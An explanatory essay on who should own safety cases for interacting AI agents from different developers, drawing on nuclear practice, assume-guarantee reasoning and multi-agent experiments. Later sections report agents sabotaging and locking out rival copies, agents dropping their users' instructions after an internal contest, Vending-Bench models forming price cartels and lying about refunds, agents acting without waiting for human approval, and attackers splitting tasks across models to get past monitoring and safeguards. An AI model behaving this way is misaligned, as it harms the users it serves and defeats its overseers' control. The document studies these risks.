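# Who must argue that AI systems from different developers are safe together

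## What a safety case is and who might own one for several AI systems

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries where a failure can kill people, such as nuclear power and aviation, and AI companies and governments have recently begun adapting it to AI models. So far each company argues for its own model. But people and firms now also use AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf by sending messages, placing orders or running software, and these agents interact with agents that other companies built. Such an interaction can go wrong even when neither agent is faulty on its own, and it is unclear who should have to show beforehand that the two are safe together.

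### Claim, argument, evidence and context

*Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the example of a claim that the fuel in a reactor keeps its radioactive fission products sealed in, both in normal operation and in the faults that engineers anticipate. The argument is the reasoning that connects this claim to the facts. An operator might reason that the fuel's metal casing fails only above a certain temperature, and that the cooling system keeps the fuel below that temperature even if a pump stops. The evidence is what supports this reasoning, such as engineering calculations, test results and operating records.

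A safety case applies only within a defined scope. ONR expects it to state which facility it covers, for how long and under which conditions. If the operator later runs the reactor harder than the case allowed for, the case no longer shows that the fuel will stay intact. A case also relies on assumptions about the facility's surroundings, such as a steady supply of cooling water. A guarantee is a result that the case shows will hold as long as those assumptions do, such as the fuel staying intact. ONR also wants the case to cover connections with other sites and with services such as power and water, including those outside the operator's control.

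### Who writes it and who has to convince whom

Here, the owner of a safety case is the party that must make the argument, keep it up to date and answer for it if it proves wrong. In British nuclear practice, the "dutyholder", the organisation responsible for the site, writes and owns the safety case, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) restated in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). ONR expects the dutyholder to understand the case's assumptions and limits, to have the technical skill to act on work that contractors did for it, and to use the case in managing the site. A company may give an employee the title of safety case owner, but the legal responsibility stays with the company.

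Another ONR guide, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities*, ties this responsibility to knowledge and control. The licence holder must know its plant and its safety case, and must control activities on its site. A reactor site has a fence and one licence holder, so the same organisation has the knowledge, the control and the legal duty. When AI agents from different companies interact, these may be split between organisations.

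*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a system is assumed to be unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. The burden of proof lies with whoever makes the safety case, so a reviewer does not have to show that the system is dangerous.

### The move to frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote one of the papers that extended safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They described a three-step process. The developer, the company that trains the model, writes the case. An internal or outside reviewer checks it. Then a decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator, decides whether the model may go into use.

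Their sketch of such a case starts with a numerical target. The model must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They then make what they call an inability argument, that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes evaluation reports, findings from outside experts who tried to provoke bad behaviour, and a forecast of how much later improvements might raise the model's abilities. They do not claim that a case of this kind would be good enough, even for near-term models.

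The reasons for giving the job to developers are that they know more than regulators about their own systems and have more money and expertise, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. The paper acknowledges drawbacks. Review depends on judgement, so a weak case may get through, and regulators who never have to work out adequate practice themselves may come to rely on the industry for their knowledge. There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Each safety case covers an individual system, which matters a good deal once agents start to interact.

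Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies, but specialists from the older industries have some criticisms of the result. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) mainly criticise the timing. In established practice, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. Work on AI safety cases mostly concerns the moment of release, and it tends to treat a model as safe because testing found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft are safe because of choices engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one step in the argument.

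They also object that one published template puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no reasoning to explain why the evidence is enough. And they warn of "paper safety", where the document rubber-stamps a conclusion and nobody uses it to manage risk. Nuclear operators seem to have the same problem. ONR rewrote its guidance in 2026 partly to turn safety cases back into working documents rather than paperwork for the regulator.

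The criticism about timing is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, who briefly mention safety cases that start before development and change throughout a system's life. But keeping a safety case current is harder for AI than for a reactor. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that an application often runs on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. A safety case written last month may therefore not describe the system running today.

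Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which hazards a safety case must cover. For agents that interact with each other, this may be the most important question in the paper. The AI literature has concentrated on what a single model can do, and the paper's worked example does the same, covering deception by the model and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a hazard is left off the list, the safety case contains no argument about it, however careful the rest of the case is.

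### Harm that arises between agents

Interaction harm is harm caused by interactions between AI agents, and it can occur even when no individual agent is faulty. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that some of these hazards are absent when each agent runs alone. Tests on single agents therefore cannot predict them.

A hospital's purchasing agent may pay up to £12 for a box of gloves, and a supplier's sales agent may accept anything above £9. Both have instructions to hold out for a better price, and they do so past the deadline. The hospital runs short of gloves, although any price between £9 and £12 would have suited both sides. This is a negotiation breakdown. For the hospital, the supplier's agent is the counterparty agent. Someone else runs it, and the hospital usually cannot inspect how it works.

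Escalation could start when a company's security agent scans an unfamiliar computer that keeps contacting the company's network. The computer belongs to another firm, whose agent treats the scan as an attack and blocks some of the company's traffic. The company's agent responds with a wider block, the other firm's agent does the same, and by morning neither business can serve its customers.

Mutual exploitation can go unnoticed for longer. For example, a travel agency's AI agent might reserve far more hotel rooms than it needs because cancelling is free, and the hotel's agent might respond to the cancellations by overbooking. Each gains at the other's expense for weeks, until a family arrives and the hotel has no room for them.

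*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination happens between agents with the same goal. Conflict happens between agents with different goals, and the paper defines it broadly as any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have left at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The unsold gloves are an example of conflict. Collusion is cooperation where the public wanted competition, as when sellers' agents keep prices up. Making each agent faithful to its user does not prevent conflict, because the users' interests may diverge.

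*Institutional AI* (2026) goes further and argues that conflict and collusion result from each agent pursuing whatever has the highest value for it, so they are not failures in the usual sense. On this reasoning, common message formats and better error handling help against miscoordination but will not remove conflict or collusion. The argument applies to agents that maximise a fixed measure of value, and how closely today's agents fit that description is an empirical question.

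Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, which have cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull over to the left. When both drove on the same simulated road, each followed the convention it had learned, and the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs. Untrained copies failed in 2 of 40. The researchers designed the clash and the models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen on a real road, but they show that training that makes sense for each agent separately can make a pair perform much worse. Two sound safety cases may fail to combine for a similar reason, since each rests on assumptions about how the other side will behave.

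### What "responsible" can mean

Who is responsible for the family without a bed depends on what "responsible" means. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the University of York, distinguishes four senses of the word, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, such as a hotel's duty to provide the rooms it sells. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever helped bring about the outcome, in this case both agents and the people who started them. Legal liability means having to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves praise or blame.

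*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, a later version of the work by Ryan and colleagues, replaces praise and blame with answerability. A person is answerable if others can fairly ask them to justify what happened, and whether they are blamed depends on the reasons they give. Ryan and colleagues found blame too condemnatory for a profession that relies on people reporting mistakes freely. They also hold that an AI system can cause what happened but can never be morally answerable for it, so some person or organisation has to be.

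In practice, these senses of responsibility can apply to different people. Someone may cause harm without being legally liable, and the law may hold someone who did not cause it, such as an employer, vicariously responsible. When many people contribute, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. The nearest human operator may then become what York researchers call a "liability sink", taking the blame for outputs they did not create and perhaps could not understand. The researchers describe these problems for single systems, and two agents from two companies involve even more contributors.

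Owning a safety case is a role responsibility that applies before any harm occurs, whereas liability, the legal duty to pay, arises afterwards. The two are connected because a safety case written to prevent an accident can become evidence in court after one. Ryan and colleagues expect courts to use it to trace how the risk arose, and Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use it to judge whether a developer was negligent. Where liability depends on fault, a careful safety case may protect its owner. Under strict liability, which requires no fault, the owner may have to pay even if the case was well argued. A firm may also have to pay for a harm it had no duty to consider in advance. There is an accountability gap where no party had to argue for safety beforehand, or where nobody can hold any party to account afterwards. European and American law differ on these points.

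Expert opinion gives some idea of who people expect to take responsibility. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate how responsible various parties are for addressing 24 AI risks, including multi-agent risks. The experts gave the highest ratings for nearly all of the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors, such as governments and standards bodies. They never rated users or affected members of the public above "moderate". However, the survey defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high rating does not show whether the experts thought developers should write the safety argument, could write it, or cause the risks.

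### Four candidates

The developer is the obvious candidate, since it already writes the safety case for its own model. It knows how it trained the model, what the tests found and which safeguards it added, so it is best placed to explain why the model behaves as it does when a counterparty agent pressures it.

The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work, such as the hospital that uses one to buy gloves. It sets the task, the spending limit and the permissions, and it can withdraw the agent. The best reason to make the deployer the owner of the safety case is that it controls what the agent is trying to do and for whom.

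A regulator normally reviews safety cases, but it could instead write one for a whole market or for a class of dealings between agents. With the right powers, it can collect records from every firm involved and notice patterns that no single participant could see.

Several parties could also own the case jointly, with each arguing for its own part and all of them answering for how the parts fit together. The reason is that each party controls only its own agent, but the outcome depends on all of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, leans toward shared responsibility in its companion report on agents. In that report, developers set the rules by which agents delegate work and share information, and deployers test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if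 each agent has passed its own evaluation. Detecting such behaviour may require joint evaluation, in which several organisations test their agents in a shared environment.

This shared answer includes the platform operator. It runs the marketplace, exchange, payment network or protocol on which agents meet, so it can set conditions of entry and may hold the only record of both sides of an interaction. The Singapore Consensus already makes whoever runs the layer that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisational boundaries. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues generally assigned a fairly low share of responsibility to a related group, the providers of computing and cloud infrastructure. One expert disagreed about multi-agent risks, arguing that these companies carry much of the traffic between agents and outside services and could require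 proof of origin for every sensitive request.

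## Why two sound safety cases can fail together: a worked negotiation

Two sound safety cases may not add up to a sound case for the pair, which is why it matters which of these candidates takes charge. A small constructed negotiation shows why, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

A buyer's agent and a seller's agent, built by different developers, are haggling over a shipment of bedding. The bedding is worth 100 more to the buyer than it costs the seller to supply, so there is a surplus of 100 to split. Each agent either concedes or holds firm. If both hold firm, there is no deal, and a care home waiting for the bedding goes without. The care home takes no part in the talks, and its loss does not appear in either agent's score.

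| | Seller's agent concedes | Seller's agent holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent concedes** | 50 to each | 30 to the buyer, 70 to the seller |
| **Buyer's agent holds firm** | 70 to the buyer, 30 to the seller | 0 to each, and no delivery |

The better choice depends on *q*, the share of negotiations in which the other side holds firm. Holding firm earns 70 only when the other side concedes, so it averages 70(1 − *q*). Conceding averages 50(1 − *q*) + 30*q*, or 50 − 20*q*. Holding firm is therefore the better choice when *q* is below 40%.

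Suppose each developer tests its agent against counterparties that hold firm 10% of the time, perhaps because the human negotiators in its records behaved that way. Against these counterparties, holding firm earns 63 on average and conceding earns 48, so each developer releases an agent that always holds firm. Talks fail in 10% of each agent's test runs, and each developer truthfully reports this in its safety case. A reviewer could rerun both sets of tests and find nothing wrong. When the two agents negotiate with each other, both hold firm and the talks fail every time.

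They fail every time only because neither agent adjusts. An agent that recognised a firm counterparty would earn more by conceding, 30 instead of 0. If the agents adapt, or if their users switch to whichever agent earns more, behaviour may settle at a symmetric mixed equilibrium, where each side holds firm 40% of the time and both choices earn 42 on average. Both sides then hold firm in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of talks, which is far better than 100% but still worse than the 10% in either safety case.

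Either developer could easily have found this fault by running its agent against a copy of itself. That test would not catch every mismatch, though. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two cars with the same training would presumably have pulled over to the same side.

### The two arguments as assumption and guarantee

Computer scientists faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits Amir Pnueli with a way to check a large system one component at a time. Each component has assumptions and guarantees, much as a safety case does.

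The buyer's developer has shown that if counterparties hold firm at most 10% of the time, talks fail at most 10% of the time. The seller's developer has shown the same. Both statements are still true after the agents meet, because an if-then statement does not become false when its condition fails, but they no longer apply. The buyer's agent holds firm 100% of the time, and the seller's safety case assumed at most 10%. Neither developer compared the two figures, because neither knew what the other's agent would do.

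*Composing Specifications*, by the computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, lists what it takes for such arguments to combine:

- Each component keeps its guarantee as long as its own assumption holds.
- The guarantees, together with whatever the outside world provides, make every component's assumption true.
- The guarantees add up to the property that the whole system needs.

The two developers have done the work that the first condition requires, but the second condition does not hold. Nobody has checked the third, because neither safety case mentions that the care home needs its bedding.

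One repair is for each developer to limit its own agent so that it holds firm in at most 10% of talks with any counterparty. Each developer's guarantee then satisfies the other's assumption. If the two agents hold firm independently of each other, both do so in 1% of talks. If the same event triggers both, such as the end of a financial quarter, both could hold firm in as many as 10%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems* (Faulkner and Nicholson, 2023) raises it as a problem for systems made up of software agents. Whether the agents fail independently depends on both of them, so neither developer can establish it alone.

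Safety engineers already use a version of this method. They divide the safety case for a large system, such as a military aircraft, into modules and record in a "contract" which guarantee of one module meets which assumption of another. A supplier can then replace a component without reopening the whole case, provided the replacement keeps the old guarantee. But whoever puts the aircraft together can ask for these contracts, and no one has that role when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent happen to meet online.

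### Arguments that go in a circle

The developers might prefer a more cautious pair of guarantees, under which the buyer's and seller's agents will each concede if the other does. Each assumption now matches the other side's guarantee exactly, but the guarantees don't ensure that either agent concedes, because both are satisfied if neither ever does. *A Logical View of Composition* reduces the pattern to two processes that each behave well provided the other does, and notes that one cannot in general conclude that both behave well.

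Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* solves this problem in some cases by requiring each guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption behind it. In the negotiation, each agent must concede in the first round whatever the other does, and in every later round as long as the other has conceded so far. The developers can then argue that both agents concede in round one, so both concede in round two, and so on. But each agent has to make its first concession without any assurance about the other.

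This works for claims that something bad never happens, such as "the agent never rejects an offer within the agreed range", because a breach occurs at a definite moment. The claim that "the agents will eventually reach a deal" is different because no finite amount of negotiation can disprove it. If each agent promises to sign once the other has signed, both can wait forever without breaking their promises. A deadline makes the claim checkable, but reaching a deal still requires one agent to sign first.

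Software that enforces guarantees of this kind has begun to appear. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, which turns an assumption and a guarantee about an agent's use of its tools into a small automaton that checks each action as the agent takes it. The paper leaves combining contracts across several agents to future work. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) is closer to the negotiation because it deals with agents that act for different people. An agent's request must come with a proof that it respects the agreed contract, and a checker verifies the proof before anything happens, so the other side does not have to know how the agent reasons. The contract can also authorise a settlement that neither client can veto later.

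Such a settlement could get the bedding delivered. Suppose the contract orders delivery at an even split whenever both agents are still holding firm at the deadline. Holding firm then earns 70 against an agent that concedes and 50 against one that also holds firm, so both agents hold firm, each side gets 50 and the care home gets its bedding. Neither developer has to change its agent, but both sides have to accept the contract beforehand, and a developer that expects to keep earning 63 from softer counterparties may refuse.

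### Which premise each candidate could establish

The developer can show how its own agent responds to many kinds of counterparty, including how often it holds firm, but not which counterparties it will meet. The 10% in its tests is a guess about other companies' products, and it may go out of date as soon as a competitor releases a new one.

The deployer knows what it told the agent to do. An instruction such as "do not go a penny over budget" could turn an agent that usually concedes into one that never does. The deployer may also be the only candidate that knows about the care home. But it generally has no access to the developer's tests and knows even less about the seller's agent.

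If the agents meet on a marketplace, the platform operator can measure how often agents hold firm and how often talks fail. It might notice that the true rate is 40% rather than 10%, though only after some deliveries have failed. If the agents negotiate by email, there may be no operator to measure these rates.

A regulator with the right powers could demand both safety cases and compare them, or set a limit on firmness for all agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* on multi-agent governance proposes evaluations and sandboxes to test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they conflict or collude. A regulator would still depend on the developers to explain how each agent works.

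The premise that failed was that each agent would behave as the other developer's safety case assumed. Establishing this takes information about both agents, so the two developers would have to work together or give someone else access to both. They could evaluate the agents jointly, but Hammond and colleagues warn that commercial sensitivity could prevent developers from coordinating their tests. In a negotiation, the problem is worse than ordinary trade secrecy, because the information needed to make the two safety cases fit together would also show each side how to take advantage of the other. For example, a seller who learns that the buyer's agent concedes nine times out of ten knows to hold firm.

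### The cost of giving way

Suppose the buyer's developer learns about the care home and makes its agent concede every time. Talks with the seller's firm agent now always succeed, and the buyer gets 30 while the seller gets 70. This is a free-rider problem, since the buyer's developer bears the burden of safety and the seller's developer takes most of the benefit without doing anything.

Conceding is still better for the buyer than a breakdown, which would leave it with nothing. But each developer would rather the other one gave way, and customers make this worse. A company choosing between a negotiating agent that earned 63 in tests and one that earned 48 has no reason to buy the second. As more companies buy the first, the share of firm agents rises from 10% towards 40%, so a developer's accurate report becomes wrong partly because its product sold well.

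Even if the parties could see all of this, they might not stop at the right point. The equilibrium at 40% balances only the buyer's and seller's gains, so it would be the same if the missing shipment were medicine. Hammond and colleagues observe that many risks from interacting agents are collective action problems of this kind, and they expect private companies to do too little about these risks unless the companies adopt common rules.

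### Twenty agents

Two developers could perhaps compare their safety cases directly. But a market with 20 agents has 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs to compare, and updating any one agent means repeating 19 of those comparisons. If every developer issues one update a month, at different times, that makes 380 comparisons a month, without accounting for different instructions from different deployers.

Testing agents in pairs may not be enough. Suppose the buyer's agent commits once a haulier's agent has confirmed a lorry, the haulier's agent confirms once the seller's has committed, and the seller's agent commits once the buyer's has. In a test of any two of them, the tester plays the missing party and gives the expected answer, so the deal goes through. When all three run together, each waits for another and the deal stalls. Twenty agents make 1,140 groups of three, and an update to one agent means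 retesting the 171 groups that include it.

Longer chains may also turn small errors into large ones. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they checked how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. It answered about 96% correctly at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost only about five percentage points on average, which a test of a single step might well have missed. Newer models would probably lose less, but repeated small losses would still add up.

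The main practical attraction of assume-guarantee reasoning is that common guarantees greatly reduce the work. If all 20 developers show that their agents meet one published standard, they need 20 checks instead of 190 pairwise ones, and when one developer updates its agents, only one check has to be repeated. However, somebody has to write the standard, and it only protects against the interactions that its writers thought of.

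### Agents that defer alone but not together

The negotiation is invented, but published work supports its main point. Hammond and colleagues argue that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon deal with one another. They explain bargaining failure much as the example does. An agent that is unsure about its counterparty has to weigh asking for a better deal against the risk of refusal, and sometimes both sides ask for too much. Because the problem comes from incentives rather than a lack of skill, making agents more capable may not solve it by default.

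They also describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues, who combined two models to produce vulnerable code: Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model with its safeguards disabled. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time, because the user gave the difficult but harmless steps to Claude 3 Opus and the easy but harmful ones to Llama 2 70B. The models are old, and because a person directed them, the result is evidence about misuse rather than about conflict between agents. Still, anyone who tested either model alone would have greatly underestimated the danger.

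Some guarantees do combine. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much a system's output can reveal about any one person. This limit weakens as more systems use the same person's data, but researchers know how to calculate by how much. Hammond and colleagues contrast this with fairness, where little is known about how the guarantees of separate systems combine. It therefore matters which property the developer has guaranteed in a safety case.

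Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, studied one property that AI developers care about a good deal. An agent is corrigible if it allows people to oversee it, correct it and switch it off. They started from a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, in which an agent can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The agent is unsure whether its action would do good or harm. Waiting is useful because the human will probably block a harmful action, and less useful if the human makes many mistakes. When the agent's belief about the value of acting follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it is willing to wait as long as

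|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / 2*β*,

where *β* measures how erratic the human's choices are. In other words, the agent defers if it is uncertain enough and the human is reliable enough.

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their joint value is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to bring in 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. When *σ* and *β* are both 1, the threshold is 0.5, so either agent alone would wait for the manager.

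Together, the two agents do not wait. If the first agent waits, the manager might run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. If the second agent is going to launch anyway, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting. By a similar calculation, the second agent expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. If neither agent randomises, the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking.

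Agrawal and colleagues trace this to the difference an agent's action makes once the other agent has acted. In the example, this difference for the first agent is 0.4 times the value of its own campaign minus 0.4 times the value of the other campaign. Its mean is 0.384, above the threshold of 0.16, so the agent no longer defers. If the two values simply added up, the difference would equal the value of the agent's own campaign whatever the other agent did, and any number of agents that defer alone would also defer together. A small departure from simple addition is enough to break this. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from acting alone will wait, but a bonus of 0.15 for acting alongside the other agent raises this to 0.55, past its threshold for acting.

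This is a mathematical result about idealised agents, and the example's value of 0.48 is close to the threshold of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues report that they found the same effect for many other ways of combining values and consider it the norm. A more serious limit here is that one person oversees both agents, which decide simultaneously and cannot communicate. They leave agents with different principals to future work and expect that case to be harder.

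An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues includes an illustration with two principals. Two countries have AI systems that respond to cyberattacks. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one system acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Either system would wait if the other were switched off. Both waiting is stable, but so is both acting, since a system that waits while the other acts gets 2 instead of 3. This is a collective failure under the paper's definition, which requires every stable outcome to be safe. A safety case has to meet much the same standard. It must give grounds for thinking that the bad outcome will not happen, not just show that a better one exists.

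Much of this support is connected to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Hammond, who is at the foundation, worked on both the risk report and the off-switch paper. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, also writes for the foundation, and cites both but adds a real case. A hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate copies of Claude, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the combination. Those copies came from one developer, which could at least have looked at all of them together. From outside the foundation, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, support the more general point, noting that other safety-critical industries have long known that components can interact to create a hazard when none has failed. Laboratory evidence of conflict between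 agents is more recent.

### Testing against the worst counterparty

A developer might reply that it doesn't need to know about other agents, because it can test against the worst possible one. In the bedding negotiation, this is an agent that always holds firm. An agent that always concedes gets at least 30 against it, and the talks never fail. No other strategy guarantees as much. The argument is no longer circular, because the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the other side will concede. The developer has no pairs of agents to check, and after an update it has to revisit only its own case.

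The agent gets a worse deal by always conceding. It earns 48 instead of 63 against the counterparties in the original tests, and it will earn 30 once others learn that it always concedes. There is no such penalty in a two-player zero-sum game such as heads-up poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Hammond and colleagues point out that an equilibrium strategy in these games guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. Most dealings between agents are not zero-sum, because both sides can gain from cooperating.

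Even the worst counterparty that a safety case considers must have limits. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, observe that no system behaves as intended if its surroundings are hostile enough. A seller's agent could accept every term and then never ship the bedding, and no concession would help the care home. The developer has to rule out such behaviour, which means making an assumption about the counterparty.

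Preparing for the worst can make things worse. A country that assumes the other side's system will act without approval does better if its own system acts too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If both countries prepare this way, both systems act. On the road, there may be no cautious choice. Whether a car pulls over to the left or the right, the worst counterparty chooses the other, so every car fails the test and the result gives no reason to prefer either side. Drivers need somebody to set a shared rule.

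Worst-case testing would work well for the bedding if every developer did it. Both agents would concede, each side would get 50, and the care home would get its delivery. But any developer that quietly stopped testing would earn 70 instead of 50, so the others would need a way to find out.

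## What developers test and argue: Anthropic's conflict experiments and the laboratories' safety reports

Unlike the other candidates, a developer can change its model. It can also run many copies together and watch how they treat one another before any customer does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published experiments on conflict between its own agents, and an outside firm has tested Claude against models from other developers. The results roughly indicate how much a developer can find and fix on its own.

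### Three agents and one program

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model contradictory orders. Each copy had to convert the same Python software into a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each had its own computer, the software was on a fourth, and none of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. The idea came from something they had seen Claude do in real use.

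The agents kept replacing one another's work. All the models soon treated this as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage the others, stopping their programs, locking them out and disguising their own actions.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to carry on, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. In the remaining episodes, the agents never settled the dispute. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 as its most capable model, reached a truce in 98% of episodes. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled the dispute within two hours.

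A rate of 98% means two or three failures in 120 episodes. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could be as high as 6 or 7%, so a safety case for anything important would need many more runs.

The figure also reflects only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed a truce. Such an episode counts as a truce, but if the software had been a clinic's booking system, patients might have been unable to make appointments for an hour.

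The terms of the agents' agreements also matter. In many of the successful episodes, the agents removed their sabotage, apologised in written notes, explained that their orders conflicted and asked a person to step in, which their users would probably have wanted. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. When it won, the losing agents dropped their users' instructions, although nothing in the agents' orders allowed them to settle the conflict among themselves.

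Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor aligning each agent individually automatically produces coordination. The claim about intelligence needs some qualification, because Mythos 5 did far better than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic responds that the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and that a more capable model can also use force sooner.

Another of its experiments supports the claim better. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game together. The older models kept proposing changes that clashed, then abandoning them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked in shared files and got most of its changes accepted, although Mythos Preview belongs to Anthropic's most capable class of models.

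Each agent in the conversion experiment had a legitimate task, and the conflict came from the combination of orders. Still, an agent that stopped to ask a person as soon as it noticed the others would have avoided most of the damage. A developer can train an agent to do this without knowing anything about the other agents, so individual alignment can prevent more damage than Anthropic's conclusion might suggest.

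### What copies of one model can show

Every agent in the conflict experiment was a Claude model, and the three in each episode were identical. This seriously limits what the experiment can show about interactions between agents from different developers.

Copies of one model tend to do the same thing at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on an early version of the game project, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents all started betraying each other at the same time. Agents that shared a system with limited capacity and could not talk to each other flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects more varied behavior outside the laboratory, where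 agents have different histories and will not all be Claude.

This similarity could bias the truce rate in either direction. Another copy of Mythos 5 is likely to accept a proposal that the first copy thinks of, so two copies may reach a truce more easily than two different models would. But two copies may also both escalate where a different model would have backed down. The 98% truce rate between copies of Mythos 5 is therefore neither a best case nor a worst case for a dispute between Mythos 5 and, say, an OpenAI agent.

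A developer can relax this assumption a little by inventing other parties for its model to deal with. In one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and knew the conditions only from the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but the agent had no warning that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% correct, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

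In another test, agents did worse if they trusted each other too little. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong choice, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of other models in only 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

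Making agents more suspicious would help with the lying scout but hurt in the group decision, where the other agents need to believe a lone dissenter. Anthropic therefore thinks that raising or lowering trust overall will only replace one failure with the other. People decide how much to trust each other partly through institutions such as courts and reputations. Agents mostly lack these, and a developer can't supply them by training.

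These tests are useful, and only a developer can run them cheaply during training. But a scripted scout that lies at a fixed rate is a fairly mild opponent. A competitor's negotiating agent could adjust its lies based on which ones worked.

### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has made Claude compete with other developers' models. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model runs a vending machine business for a year, buying stock, setting prices and answering customers. In the Arena version, several models have machines at the same location and can email one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes the instructions, which tell each agent to maximise its profits relative to its competitors' and warn that all but the most profitable agents will be shut down.

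Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release, but none of them took effect here, so Andon Labs' findings also apply to Mythos 5.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describe a series of Claude models, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports Andon Labs' findings on another model in the series, Opus 5.

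| Claude model | What Andon Labs found |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Price cartels, lies about paying refunds, and use of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Price-fixing, though less often, and threats of price wars, but no deception that the testers could find |
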